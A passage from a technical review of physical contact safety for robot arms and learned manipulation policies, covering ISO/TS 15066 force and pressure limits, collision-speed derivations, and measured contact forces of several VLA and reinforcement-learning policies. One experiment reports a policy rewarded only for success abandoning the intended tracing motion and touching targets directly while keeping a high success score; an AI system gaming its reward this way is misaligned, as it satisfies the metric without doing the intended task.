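In all the experiments above, one object was pushed against the body from one side, but a robot hand with several fingers can also squeeze a person's finger between two of its own or pinch a fold of skin. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, describes a research hand with a fingertip force of 34.4 N. That is far below the 150 N that Behrens and colleagues propose as a limit for blunt pressing on the pad of the forefinger. Over a contact area of half a square centimetre, however, the same force produces a pressure of 69 N/cm², about the same as their semi-sharp limit of 70 N/cm² for that spot. Pei also cites Chinese market trackers who expect shipments of such hands to grow from about 19,000 in 2025 to 70,000 in 2026, so the lack of data on squeezing and pinching is becoming more important.

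Doctors advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscle because it lies close to vital nerves. The researchers instead estimated its limits by multiplying the temple's limits by 1.2. An engineer shouldn't treat that estimate as permission for a robot to touch someone's neck.

### Standards in preparation

In June 2025, ISO marked the 2016 specification for revision and began work on ISO 15066-1. *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the new document under the subtitle "Biomechanical thresholds and data". DIN gives its status as an approved work item, an early stage before a working draft. The planned title covers contact with "robots or moving machine parts", so the new limits may also apply to other machines. DGUV has submitted its newer impact measurements to the committees and expects the next revision to take them into account. Until then,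 the 2016 figures remain official.

ISO 10218-2 is a poor fit for mobile robots that must balance actively to stay upright, including two-legged and four-legged ones. Another standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover these robots in industrial settings, but not humanoids in home kitchens. It was still a working draft in January 2026, according to *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026), an opinion piece by the founder of a company that sells robot safety software.

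ISO 13482 is closer to that case. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and ISO later began revising it to cover service robots in general. Anyone assessing a home robot should check which edition is in force.

### Picking a limit for a learned policy

A learned policy may move the arm anywhere within reach, so the safest force and pressure limits are those for the most sensitive body part a person could plausibly put there. For someone seated at a table, that is the face, unless the robot has a separate, reliable limit on arm height.

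The engineer then has to decide whether the body part could recoil. The safest assumption is that it can't when it is near a table, a wall or the robot's own body. For blunt contact, the lower of the ISO limit and the newer measurement is a reasonable choice until ISO publishes its revision.

Suppose a robot's gripper presses a person's forearm against a table with 50 N. This force is acceptable because it is below the 100 N blunt limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for the forearm muscle. Their semi-sharp limit is 50 N/cm², so the gripper must also spread the force over at least 1 cm². In practice it needs a larger area, because pressure peaks at the edges of a contact and the limit applies to the peak.

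That still doesn't make the contact painless. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, the fitted curve for the forearm muscle predicts that about one person in five would feel pain at 50 N. Lowering the limit to about 33 N would reduce that to one in twenty. A factory might accept the higher limit for trained staff who rarely touch the robot. The lower limit is easier to justify for a home robot that may bump into the same person every day, though even that limit is based on data from healthy adults.

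None of these force limits applies if the policy may pick up a knife or a fork. The closest figure is the 0.02 J for a clamped edge, which is so low that the robot could do hardly any useful work. It makes more sense to keep such objects away from the robot, or to have it stop whenever someone comes within reach while it is holding one.

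## Turning a body limit into a speed and energy limit

A controller can't soften an impact once it has begun, so engineers use the force a body part can take to calculate how fast the robot may be moving when it touches that part. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for this, which can be derived in a few lines of school physics. The derivation also shows where the formula can go wrong.

### Two masses and a spring

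The standard simplifies the collision to two blocks with a spring between them. The robot is a block of mass m_R moving at speed v, and the body part is a block of mass m_H at rest. The spring has stiffness k and represents skin and flesh. The mass m_R is the robot's effective mass, meaning the mass it brings to a collision at a given point and in a given direction.

As the spring shortens, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both blocks move at the same speed, u, because the spring then stops shortening. Momentum is conserved, so

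m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × u.

The kinetic energy is ½ × m_R × v² before the contact and ½ × (m_R + m_H) × u² at the peak. Putting in the value of u and subtracting gives the energy that has gone into the spring:

E = ½ × μ × v², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).

Engineers call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k), so the force reaches its limit F_max when F_max²/(2k) = ½ × μ × v². Solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

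v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

The standard reaches this result by assuming that the two bodies don't bounce apart. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) criticises that assumption as highly conservative, since real collisions involve some bounce. Zanella and colleagues answer convincingly that the force peaks before any bounce begins, so the bounce can't change the speed limit.

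### A worked example

Thumm and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 4.26 kg for their Schunk arm at the point where it struck a test pendulum. Kirschner and colleagues report that the standard uses a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm for a hand. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the force limit for the back of the hand as 280 N in the first half second and 140 N after that.

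With these numbers, the hand may absorb 280² / (2 × 75,000) = 0.52 J, close to ISO's listed energy limit of 0.49 J. For a reduced mass of 0.53 kg, the permitted speed is 1.4 m/s. The robot carries 4.2 J at that speed, but only about an eighth of it goes into the flesh, because the hand is light and gets knocked away. In the model, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after first touch.

If the hand is lying on a table, it can't move away. The model treats this as an infinitely heavy hand, so 1/m_H disappears and

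v_max = F_max / √(k × m_R) = 280 / √(75,000 × 4.26) = 0.50 m/s.

All of the robot's kinetic energy now goes into the hand. If the gripper holds something with a sharp edge, the limit is the 0.02 J at which a clamped edge may break the skin. Setting ½ × 4.26 kg × v² equal to 0.02 J gives a speed limit of 0.10 m/s.

| Contact with the 4.26 kg arm | Limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Free hand, blunt | 280 N | 1.4 m/s |
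| Clamped hand, blunt, robot withdraws within half a second | 280 N | 0.50 m/s |
| Free hand, sharp edge | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Clamped hand, blunt, robot may keep pressing | 140 N | 0.25 m/s |
| Clamped face, blunt | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Clamped hand, sharp edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

"Free" and "clamped" are the two ends of a range. If someone tenses their arm so that the whole limb takes the blow, the mass behind the hand rises to about 5.6 kg, and the permitted speed falls from 1.4 to 0.66 m/s. The standard gives the thigh of a standing person an effective mass of 75 kg, that of the whole body, because a leg bearing weight can't swing away. In experiments on pig feet, Kirschner and colleagues also saw more injuries when they put more mass behind the struck foot.

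Accounting for clamping only by halving the force limit is an easy mistake that leads to badly wrong speeds. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standard does this without changing the mass of the body part. For the hand in the example, 140 N with a mass of 0.6 kg gives 0.70 m/s, nearly three times the 0.25 m/s for a hand that can't move.

The second mistake is to confuse the robot's kinetic energy with the energy that reaches the body. With a limit of 0.49 J, the arm may move at 0.48 m/s if the limit applies to the robot's own energy, or at 1.4 m/s if it applies to the energy transferred to a free hand. Zanella and colleagues found that many papers don't make clear which one they limit. Applying the limit to the robot's own energy is safe whether or not the hand is clamped, so it is the better default when in doubt.

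### How heavy is a robot arm?

The effective mass is the hardest number in the formula to get right. The standard offers a simple rule:

m_R = M/2 + m_L,

where M is the total mass of the arm's moving parts and m_L is the payload, including the gripper. The rule gives one value for the whole workspace. Even so, different engineers can get different answers from it. For the same model of arm, the UR10e, *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* uses 15 kg and Kirschner and colleagues use 10.9 kg, because they started from different figures for the moving mass.

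In reality, the effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact. A broom handle hinged to the ceiling swings sideways easily, but pushing it straight up means pushing against the ceiling. Similarly, a robot arm gives way fairly easily when its elbow is bent, but feels extremely heavy along its length when it is nearly straight. Under ISO/TS 15066, engineers are to avoid contact in such near-singular poses.

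The more exact formula, which the roboticist Oussama Khatib published in 1995, is

1/m(q, n) = nᵀ J(q) B(q)⁻¹ J(q)ᵀ n.

Here q is the list of joint angles and n is the direction of the blow. The matrix J(q) converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and B(q) describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration. The right-hand side is the contact point's acceleration per newton of force along n, so its inverse is a mass.

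The simple rule permits too high a speed wherever the exact mass is larger than M/2 + m_L. Where the exact mass is smaller, the rule makes the robot slower than necessary. Zanella and colleagues sampled poses of a Franka arm across its workspace and found that the simple rule generally gave lower speeds.

The standard's formula can underestimate the contact force just above a table, where a descending arm is most likely to trap a hand. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* reports 934 tests in which one of two robot arms drove downwards onto a force gauge as stiff as a hand. The forces varied by more than 100% across the workspace and were highest close to the base and low down. For a UR10e moving at 0.30 m/s, 70 cm out from its base, the formula predicts about 320 N at any height. A curve fitted to the measurements gives about 240 N at 46 cm above the base, but about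 390 N at 14 cm.

A test by Kirschner and colleagues suggests that engineers should not simply switch to the exact formula. They ran a Franka arm into a gauge imitating a clamped hand. The simple rule gives this arm a mass of 5.5 kg, and the exact formula gives 2.9 kg. At 0.40 m/s, the speed they derived from the simple rule, the force near the middle of the workspace was 289 N, just over the 280 N limit. At 0.55 m/s, the speed from the exact formula, it was 413 N. Both readings are roughly what the collision model would give for a mass of 7 kg.

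So the force prediction got worse when the mass estimate improved. In the first test, the rule's overestimate of the mass probably compensated for something missing from the model, which Kirschner and colleagues suspect is the arm's contact detection and braking. They also measured 427 N from a Techman arm at 0.28 m/s, where the simple rule predicted 280 N. They advise against using the formula for impacts on a clamped hand. For the back and shoulders, the formula mostly overestimates the force, often by more than 100 N.

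The formula is still useful for a first estimate and for seeing which factors matter most. Until someone has measured the particular arm, it makes sense to use the larger of the two masses and leave a generous margin.

### Why 0.25 m/s is not a safe speed for every robot

Many engineers skip the calculation and limit the robot to 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues describe a reduced-speed mode in the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2 that treats any contact below this speed as safe. The worked example gives the same limit for a clamped hand that the robot may keep pressing, but an arm with a different mass would have a different limit.

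Kinetic energy grows with mass, so a fixed speed doesn't guarantee a fixed energy. At 0.25 m/s, the model reaches the 280 N limit for a clamped hand when the effective mass is about 17 kg. It reaches the energy limit for a clamped face at 3.5 kg, which is less than the mass of the Schunk arm. Real arms may exert more force than the model predicts. The fitted curve for the UR10e, which is sold as a collaborative arm, gives about 330 N at 0.25 m/s, 70 cm out and 14 cm up.

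Sharp objects are a bigger problem for the rule. A clamped edge reaches the 0.02 J limit at 0.25 m/s with only 0.64 kg behind it, and almost any arm that can lift a plate is heavier than that. The Schunk arm would have 0.13 J at this speed, nearly seven times the limit.

The rule also slows the arm unnecessarily, holding it to 0.25 m/s even where the only possible contact is a blunt one with a free hand, for which the model's limit is 1.4 m/s. Thumm and colleagues simulated an arm working beside people whose movements they had recorded. With a constant cap of 0.25 m/s, the arm covered 38.5% of the path it would have covered without the cap.

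### What the model leaves out

The derivation treats the robot as a block that coasts into the person, but a real arm has motors. Suppose they push with a steady force P throughout the impact on a clamped hand. The spring then has to absorb the work done by the motors as well as the kinetic energy, and the peak force becomes

F = P + √(P² + k × m_R × v²).

With P = 50 N and the arm moving at 0.50 m/s, the peak force rises from 280 N to about 335 N. To stay within 280 N, the arm would have to slow to 0.40 m/s. If P is 140 N or more, no speed is low enough, because a force applied suddenly to a spring produces a peak force of twice its size.

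For a soft arm, this effect is small at first. A virtual spring of 1,000 N/m adds only about 2 N by the time the force peaks, because the target has moved a few millimetres past the hand. A stiff, position-controlled arm can add far more. The collision formula doesn't cover the pressing phase, so the robot needs a limit on how hard its motors may press as well as a speed limit.

How the arm reacts to contact also determines which force limit applies. In the tests for *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, the UR10e bounced back from the gauge, while a KUKA arm stayed in contact and oscillated. The researchers argue that an engineer could therefore use a limit of 280 N for the UR10e but only 140 N for the KUKA. Because permitted speed is proportional to force, the lower limit halves the KUKA's permitted speed.

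The model also assumes that the person is standing still, although v is strictly the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. Thumm and colleagues take 1.6 m/s from a machinery standard as the fastest that a person's body parts move towards a robot, but they assume for their contact limits that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s would hit even a stationary Schunk arm with about 320 N, which is over the limit. Limiting the robot's speed cannot prevent this, so an engineer can only pad the arm and keep sharp objects off it.

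The last unknown is the contact area, which the engineer rarely knows in advance because it depends on which part of the gripper touches first and at what angle. When the pressure limit sets the permitted speed, halving the area halves that speed. If the corner of a gripper touches a clamped hand over half a square centimetre, the slow-pressing limit of 170 N/cm² from Behrens and colleagues allows 85 N, and the Schunk arm may move at only 0.15 m/s. Because the limit is for slow pressing, this speed is cautious for a brief tap.

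### When the policy chooses the pose, the speed and the tool

A learned policy changes most of these numbers as it runs. The robot may reach for the same cup with a bent elbow in one attempt and a nearly straight arm in the next, and it may be holding a sponge or a fork.

Part of this is easy to handle without any touch sensing. Joint encoders supply the angles, so a computer with a good model of the arm can recalculate the effective mass many times a second. It still doesn't know from which direction a person will be hit. Thumm and colleagues get around this by limiting kinetic energy,

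T = ½ × q̇ᵀ B(q) q̇,

where q̇ is the list of joint speeds. For a contact partway along the arm, they count only the speeds of the joints up to that point. The calculation needs no contact direction, and it gives the most energy that the moving arm could bring to a blow, leaving aside what the motors add.

Action chunks help too, because they show the intended speed in advance. With a target every 20 milliseconds, a speed limit of 0.50 m/s allows at most 10 mm between neighbouring targets, and a limit of 0.10 m/s allows 2 mm. A controller beneath the policy can check this spacing before the arm moves, although an arm that has fallen behind its targets may briefly move faster than the spacing implies while it catches up.

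It is harder to determine what the robot is holding. The object's weight has a modest effect on the speed limit because mass enters the formula under a square root. If the Schunk arm picks up a 2 kg pan, the limit for a clamped hand falls from 0.50 to 0.41 m/s. Replacing a blunt object with a sharp-edged one cuts the limit to a fifth of its value. The limit for blunt contact also changes almost threefold depending on whether the hand can recoil. An engineer with limited time should therefore work on recognising sharp objects and possible clamping before refining the mass estimate.

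*Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* concludes that a robot can avoid causing open wounds, even on a clamped hand, if it adjusts its speed using injury data for the object's shape. But those data cover only a few test shapes, and a robot running a learned policy in a kitchen may pick up a broken glass whose shape nobody has tested.

A robot that can't tell what it might hit has to limit its speed as if every contact could be the most dangerous one. Zanella and colleagues calculated this limit for a Franka arm with no gripper. If every contact might be with a clamped face, the arm may move at only about 0.10 m/s, even without accounting for sharp tools. At that speed, it takes six seconds to reach 60 cm across a table. With reliable information that it could only hit a person's unclamped arm or torso, it could move more than ten times as fast.

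## How hard learned policies press, and what training can change

An engineer can calculate a safe speed for an arm, but can only find out how hard a learned policy presses after contact by measuring it, because the force depends on where the policy places its next targets. Standard tests of VLAs rarely measure this force. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that the usual benchmarks score whether the robot reached its goal before time ran out. A robot that slams a bottle into a shelf therefore gets full marks as long as the bottle ends up there in time.

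### Contact forces of four policies

The most direct comparison comes from a simulation in *PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a six-jointed arm traced the inner edge of a rubber ring with a probe 1.5 mm in radius, touching four regions along the way. The ring lay up to 2 cm from its usual position. The policies received two camera images and the joint angles. The simulator also had a force sensor, but the researchers used its readings only for scoring and later training, never as input to the policies.

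Three of the policies learned only by imitation, each from 800 demonstrations. ACT (Action Chunking Transformer) is a small network that produces an action chunk in one pass. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk over several passes. π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, is a VLA with about 3 billion parameters. The fourth policy, PAC-ACT, is the ACT policy after further training by trial and error, with a penalty for excessive force. Each policy ran for 50 episodes of 30 seconds.

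| | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 | PAC-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with any reading above 60 N | 20% | 56% | 88% | 6% |
| Share of all readings above 60 N | 4.6% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| "Median peak force" | 105 N | 6.8 N | 8.4 N | 20.7 N |
| Mean force | 39 N | 12 N | 33 N | 3.9 N |
| Highest force | 8,450 N | 3,140 N | 7,350 N | 121 N |
| Task success (separate test) | 60% | 60% | 79% | 100% |

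Of the three imitation-trained policies, π0.5 was the best at the task. It also exceeded 60 N in the most episodes, 44 out of 50.

The highest forces shouldn't be taken literally. ACT reached 8,450 N, the weight of a small car, by driving the probe into a perfectly rigid table. A real tabletop arm would stall or trip a protective stop well below that force. *GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes contact forces from physics simulators such as MuJoCo, which Pang and colleagues used, as often noisy. The number of episodes above 60 N is a better guide than the maximum, though it also comes from a simulator.

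### Why medians and averages mislead

Diffusion Policy and π0.5 are gentler than ACT by the medians, but the episode counts give the opposite order. The median describes a typical contact, so it doesn't reflect the unusual ones that hurt people.

The reported medians also don't fit a reading of "peak force" as the highest force in each episode. More than half of Diffusion Policy's episodes went above 60 N, so its median would have to be above 60 N. Four-fifths of ACT's episodes stayed below 60 N, so its median would have to be 60 N or less. Yet the reported median is higher for ACT than for Diffusion Policy. Pang and colleagues don't define the measure, and they may have taken the median over separate contacts instead of over episodes. Whatever the explanation, neither the 6.8 N nor the 8.4 N median is evidence that a policy is safe.

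The other figures allow a rough estimate of how long each policy pressed too hard, assuming every episode ran its full 30 seconds. ACT spent about 7 seconds above 60 N in each of the ten episodes where it exceeded that force, π0.5 just under 2 seconds in each of its 44, and Diffusion Policy about 1 second in each of its 28. So ACT exceeded the limit less often but stayed above it much longer, which would be worse for a clamped hand.

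Averages hide even more. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, studies that report an average force typically calculate it as

F̄ = (1/T) × Σ ‖F(t)‖,

the sum of all force readings in an episode divided by their number. A robot that touches nothing for 9.9 seconds and then hits someone with 200 N for a tenth of a second has an average force of 2 N.

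Counting how often the force exceeds a limit avoids this problem, but the review notes that the result depends on the chosen limit and the quality of the sensor. The counts in the four-policy comparison may also be too low, because its simulated sensor gave only ten readings a second. The force in a collision with a hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds, so a short impact could fall entirely between two readings.

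### A limit for the task is not a limit for skin

The 60 N limit applies to the probing task and is not a safety limit for contact with people. A flat tip with a radius of 1.5 mm has an area of 0.07 cm², so 60 N produces about 850 N/cm². For slow pressing, Behrens and colleagues propose limits of 170 N/cm² on the back of the hand and 50 N/cm² on the forearm. This tip would reach those limits at 12 N and 3.5 N. PAC-ACT's average force of 3.9 N is above the forearm figure. Behrens and colleagues used a much wider block with rounded edges, so a thin probe may well do damage at pressures below their limits.

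With a broad, padded palm, on the other hand, 60 N would be within their blunt limits for both the hand and the forearm.

### Better policies are not automatically gentler

Fan and colleagues compared success and safety across 24 VLA policies, again in simulation. They left the tasks of two common benchmarks unchanged and checked each run against up to eight rules. One rule caps contact force at 200 N. Others forbid moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees.

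Fifteen of the policies completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of their runs. GR00T-N1.7's completion rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but 72% of its runs were safe, compared with 77% for OpenVLA-7B.

These percentages aren't injury rates, because a nudged salt shaker counts as a violation and no people appear in the scenes. The force ceiling also wouldn't protect a person in every case, since ISO/TS 15066 allows only 140 N for sustained pressing on the back of the hand. But the results are good evidence that a developer can raise the success rate a lot without making the robot's contact any safer.

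### Why the policies press so hard

Part of the problem is that the contact is often hidden from the camera, as in the failed key insertions that Parés-Morlans and colleagues recorded. Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*, for which they trained a humanoid to hug people and shake their hands. They explain that in close contact the person is partly hidden or outside the camera's view, so software that estimates body pose fails when the robot needs it most.

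Learned policies also fail for reasons other than missing information. In nearly 2,500 trials on a real arm, Parés-Morlans and colleagues found two kinds of failure. In a precision failure, the plug catches on the rim of the socket, the policy can't make the sub-millimetre correction that would free it, and the force rises and stays high. In a force failure, the policy doesn't respond to the contact force and may, for example, stop before the plug is fully in.

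The researchers suspected that the usual training method contributes to the precision failures. π0.5 is trained to remove random noise from demonstrated motions. Examples with only a little noise should teach it small corrections, but few of its training examples are like this. When the researchers increased the share of such examples about sixfold, average success over five tasks rose from 39% to 56% without any force input. They did not measure force, but a plug that goes in cleanly should not press on the rim.

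Slow computation adds to the force. In the four-policy comparison, π0.5 took 183 milliseconds on average to produce a chunk, and one pass in twenty took more than 650 milliseconds. In *ForceDelta-VLA*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of delay directly on real robots inserting USB and power plugs. When they delayed each new chunk by an extra 200 milliseconds, the mean peak force in successful trials rose by 9.6 N for a policy that computes whole chunks. Delay can't be the whole explanation, though, because ACT was the fastest of the three imitation-trained policies that Pang and colleagues tested, yet it spent the longest above 60 N once it had exceeded that force.

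Most demonstrations also lack the force data a policy would need to copy a gentle touch. *ForceVLA2* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, 2026) notes that large robot datasets rarely include force. Open X-Embodiment combines more than a million recorded robot motions, but only some of its component datasets contain force data.

Without force data, a policy can copy the demonstrated positions exactly and still press too hard. If the robot's table is 1 cm higher than the one in the demonstration, an arm with a virtual spring stiffness of 1,000 N/m presses with an extra 10 N.

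Demonstrations also usually show the task going right. Pang and colleagues kept only successful ones, so ACT had no examples to imitate once it drifted off course, which is when it drove the probe into the table. Doubling the number of these demonstrations to 1,600 raised ACT's success rate only from 60% to 66%.

### Penalising force during training

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, lets a policy practise situations that demonstrations leave out. Pang and colleagues let the trained ACT policy practise in the simulator. They rewarded it for touching each new region and finishing the task, and penalised abrupt motion, detours, wasted time and too much force. Another penalty kept its motions close to the original policy's.

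After this training, the share of episodes with forces above 60 N fell from 20% to 6%. The arm also finished the task in 17 seconds on average instead of 49, so gentler contact doesn't necessarily make a robot slower overall. The researchers judged from videos that the arm moved faster between contacts and slowed down near them.

All the penalties applied at once, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the force penalty. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, provide better evidence. They trained a simulated UR3e arm to take small objects from a person's open palm, and they varied the parts of the reward:

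| Reward during training | Episodes above 50 N on the hand |
|---|---|
| Reaching the object only | 52% |
| Reaching, with a force term | 13% |
| Reaching, with a doubled force term and terms for smooth motion and for smaller steps near the hand | 0.2% |

The first force term alone removed three-quarters of the hard contacts without slowing the robot. Much of the remaining improvement probably came from a better approach.

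A force penalty makes training favour gentle contact, which scores higher, but it does not rule out a hard blow. In this reward, touching the object earns 500 points and, with the final weights, each newton above 50 N subtracts 2. Ignoring the smaller terms, a blow of 100 N still earns 400 points, and the blow would have to reach 300 N to cancel the bonus.

The wrong reward can also change what the robot does in ways the success rate doesn't show. In a side experiment, Pang and colleagues rewarded only success and removed one of the terms that kept the policy close to its starting point. The arm stopped tracing the ring and touched several target boundaries directly. Its best success rate was still 88.5%.

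Developers can also train a VLA on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Fan and colleagues did this with π0.5, using their own rule checks as labels, and raised the share of runs that broke no rule from 85.0% to 90.8% on one set of tabletop tasks.

### Giving the policy a force signal

If a policy presses too hard because it has no force information, simply adding force readings to its inputs doesn't work well. When Li and colleagues did this with π0, the predecessor of π0.5, its average success over five contact tasks went from 18% to 17%.

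Parés-Morlans and colleagues tested whether two existing VLAs with force input, ForceVLA and TA-VLA, use that input. They retrained both on three tasks with random noise in place of the sensor readings. The drop in performance was statistically significant only for ForceVLA on key insertion. A robot can therefore have a good wrist sensor and a policy that makes little use of it. An assessor who sees "force-aware" in a product description should ask for the results of this test.

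Force readings are close to zero most of the time, so only a small part of the training data shows why they matter. A method called FACT gives the policy two seconds of force history and stops the force-processing part of the network from learning when the robot isn't touching anything. FACT raised average success from 56% to 66%. On key insertion, replacing the force readings with noise cut its success from 60% to 5%, so this policy clearly depends on the sensor.

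*FR-VLA* (2026) addresses the same problem by estimating the phase of the task from the images and the instruction, then adjusting the weight it gives to force readings. In one recorded cable insertion, the plug jammed twice, and both times the robot drew back and tried again instead of pushing on. A robot that has trapped someone's forearm should also draw back, but nobody trained or tested this one for that.

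Li and colleagues built ForceVLA2, a model that outputs a desired force as well as a position. In one test, they rotated a vase so that its surface no longer lined up with the arm's original path. The arm slid along the vase and kept wiping. Policies without this ability continued on their original path and often overloaded the arm.

ForceDelta-VLA is designed to reduce the effect of slow computation. A large model plans the motion without force data, taking about 190 milliseconds for each chunk. A much smaller network uses recent force readings to adjust the planned motion in only 2.4 milliseconds. Dong and colleagues tested it on nine tasks, and mean peak force was about 26% lower than with ForceVLA. It fell from 16.0 to 11.8 N on a single arm and from 16.8 to 12.5 N on a robot with two arms. When they switched off the force correction on four of the tasks, the peaks rose by about 4 N,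 so the correction itself seems to reduce force.

However, these averages include only successful trials, which were 54% of ForceVLA's trials and 82% of ForceDelta-VLA's. They leave out the failures, where high force is most likely. Dong and colleagues report that in some failures, the planned motion often kept advancing after a connector jammed, and the correction didn't pull back far enough to free it. The 26% figure doesn't include how hard the robot pressed in those trials. The robots also estimated the forces from their joint torques, with no separate sensor to check them.

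A force signal can change how soft the arm is as well as what the policy does. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reads a force/torque sensor 1,000 times a second and lowers the stiffness of the virtual spring, to as little as a fifth of its original value, when the force gets too high. If the target stayed the same, the steady push would also fall to as little as a fifth. But the VLA sends new targets about three times a second, and if they move further into the obstacle, the force rises again.

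### Compliance learned in simulation

Policies can also learn to give way without any force sensor on the robot. Lu and colleagues trained a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid while simulated springs pushed and pulled on its shoulders, elbows and hands, with forces of up to about 25 N. The controller had to imitate an idealised arm, which a virtual spring and damper draw towards the planned position with a force f. The force has a cap, τ:

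f_limited = min(1, τ/‖f‖) × f.

Below the cap τ, the force grows with the distance to the target, as in ordinary impedance control. The formula scales any larger force down to τ. The cap varied between 5 and 15 N during training, and the user can change it while the robot is running.

A "teacher" policy was first trained with the true contact forces from the simulator. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher's behaviour using only what the real robot can measure, mainly its joint angles, its recent commands and the rotation of its body. The student can probably detect a push from the difference between the commanded and actual joint angles.

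The researchers tested the real robot by pushing on its wrist with a handheld force gauge. With the force cap set to 10 N, the arm gave way at around 10 N in several postures. Moving the arm took 24.6 N under a policy trained only to follow motions and 51.1 N under one trained to withstand strong forces. The robot also hugged a mannequin covered with pressure pads. With the capped policy, its forces stayed steady even when the mannequin stood in the wrong place, while the other two policies pressed harder or couldn't maintain the hug.

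This is the most encouraging result for robots without touch sensing, but the real arm can exceed the force cap. The cap applies to an idealised arm that the real one only imitates, and Lu and colleagues measured occasional overshoots of 1 to 3 N, which are large relative to a 5 N cap. Training explicitly penalised unsafe force only when it was more than 10 N above the cap. The cap also applies separately to six points on the arms, so the total force of a two-armed hug could be several times the cap.

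Lu and colleagues calculate that 15 N on a quarter of a square centimetre gives a pressure of 60 N/cm². This is half the ISO limit they cite for the chest, but slightly above the newer limit of 50 N/cm² that Behrens and colleagues propose for the breastbone. Spread over the 16 cm² of a typical hugging contact, the same force gives less than 1 N/cm².

The gauge and the mannequin tested fairly slow contact, so the results don't cover an arm that swings into someone.

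*Opt2VLA* (2026) describes another humanoid whose policy regulates contact force without external force sensor readings. The researchers measured the real forces with a force plate and a separate sensor in 30 trials each of wiping, pushing a box and picking one up. They analysed only the sustained part of each contact, so their results don't cover the first impact either.

### Taking objects from people's hands

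Most of these experiments involved plugs, boards and mannequins, but Mulkana and colleagues tested ContactRL on people. Twelve healthy volunteers held out small objects on their palms, and a real UR3e arm picked them up. Each volunteer did this three times with each of five objects in each of two positions, for a total of 360 handovers. The arm's wrist sensor recorded the force 250 times a second.

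Every peak force was below 10 N, 95% were below 7 N, and most were under 3 N. Forces were highest with a cylinder and a screw and lowest with a cube, so the object's shape affects how hard the gripper touches the hand. These forces are small compared with the 150 N that Behrens and colleagues propose for slow, blunt pressing on the back of the hand, although a narrow gripper finger could still produce a high pressure.

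The trained policy ran with a filter that limited the arm's kinetic energy to 0.30 J, and the researchers didn't repeat the handovers without it, so the trials don't show what the policy would do by itself. The volunteers also knew what to expect and had instructions to be careful. In a separate accuracy test, half of the arm's reaches ended more than 1 cm from the target, and some volunteers moved their hands slightly to complete the pickup. A person who isn't paying attention, or whose hand is resting on a table, wouldn't make these adjustments.

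A smaller issue is that the published test for the effect of object shape has degrees of freedom that match eight participants, not twelve, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Sensors needed, and why training is no guarantee

The methods differ in what the robot must be able to sense while it is working:

| Method | Source | Force signal needed by the running policy | What the tests measured |
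|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-ACT | Pang and colleagues | None | Forces in simulation |
| ContactRL | Mulkana and colleagues | None | Forces in simulation, and on 12 people with a filter |
| GentleHumanoid | Lu and colleagues | None | Forces on a gauge and a mannequin |
| ForceDelta-VLA | Dong and colleagues | Estimate from joint torques | Peak force in successful trials |
| FACT | Parés-Morlans and colleagues | Wrist force/torque sensor | Task success |
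| ForceVLA2 | Li and colleagues | Force/torque sensor at the end of the arm | Task success |
| FR-VLA | *FR-VLA* | The arm's built-in force/torque sensor | Task success |

An ALOHA arm has neither joint torque sensors nor a wrist sensor, so its owner could use only the methods that need no force signal from the robot. Those methods use force information from a simulator during training, so they work only to the extent that simulated contact resembles real contact. ContactRL's simulator represented the human hand as a flat plate weighing half a kilogram. PAC-ACT has not yet run on a real robot.

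Methods that use a force signal can react to a contact that nobody foresaw, but whether they react correctly still depends on what they learned. Dong and colleagues also tested several policies on objects that weren't in the training data. ImplicitRDP, which has a force input, had averaged peaks of about 15 N on the familiar tasks. With the new objects, its peaks averaged 46 N in the five of 30 trials where it succeeded, while ForceDelta-VLA stayed at 13.6 N. The two policies had produced similar peak forces on the familiar tasks, and neither had ever pressed on a person.

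A trained policy that usually presses gently under test conditions can still press hard. PAC-ACT was trained with a force penalty on the exact task it was tested on, and only the position of one part varied slightly, yet it exceeded 60 N in 3 of 50 episodes. Mulkana and colleagues saw the same weakness in their own policy. When they added random variation to its actions in simulation, the arm produced sudden bursts of speed late in the approach. They concluded that the policy alone could not guarantee safety, so they added the energy filter before using it near anyone's hand.

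## What a language model can and cannot do for contact safety

Many robots now take instructions in ordinary language, so a developer might try to make one safe by telling it to be gentle. How the language model is connected to the motors determines whether that instruction changes the force on a person's arm.

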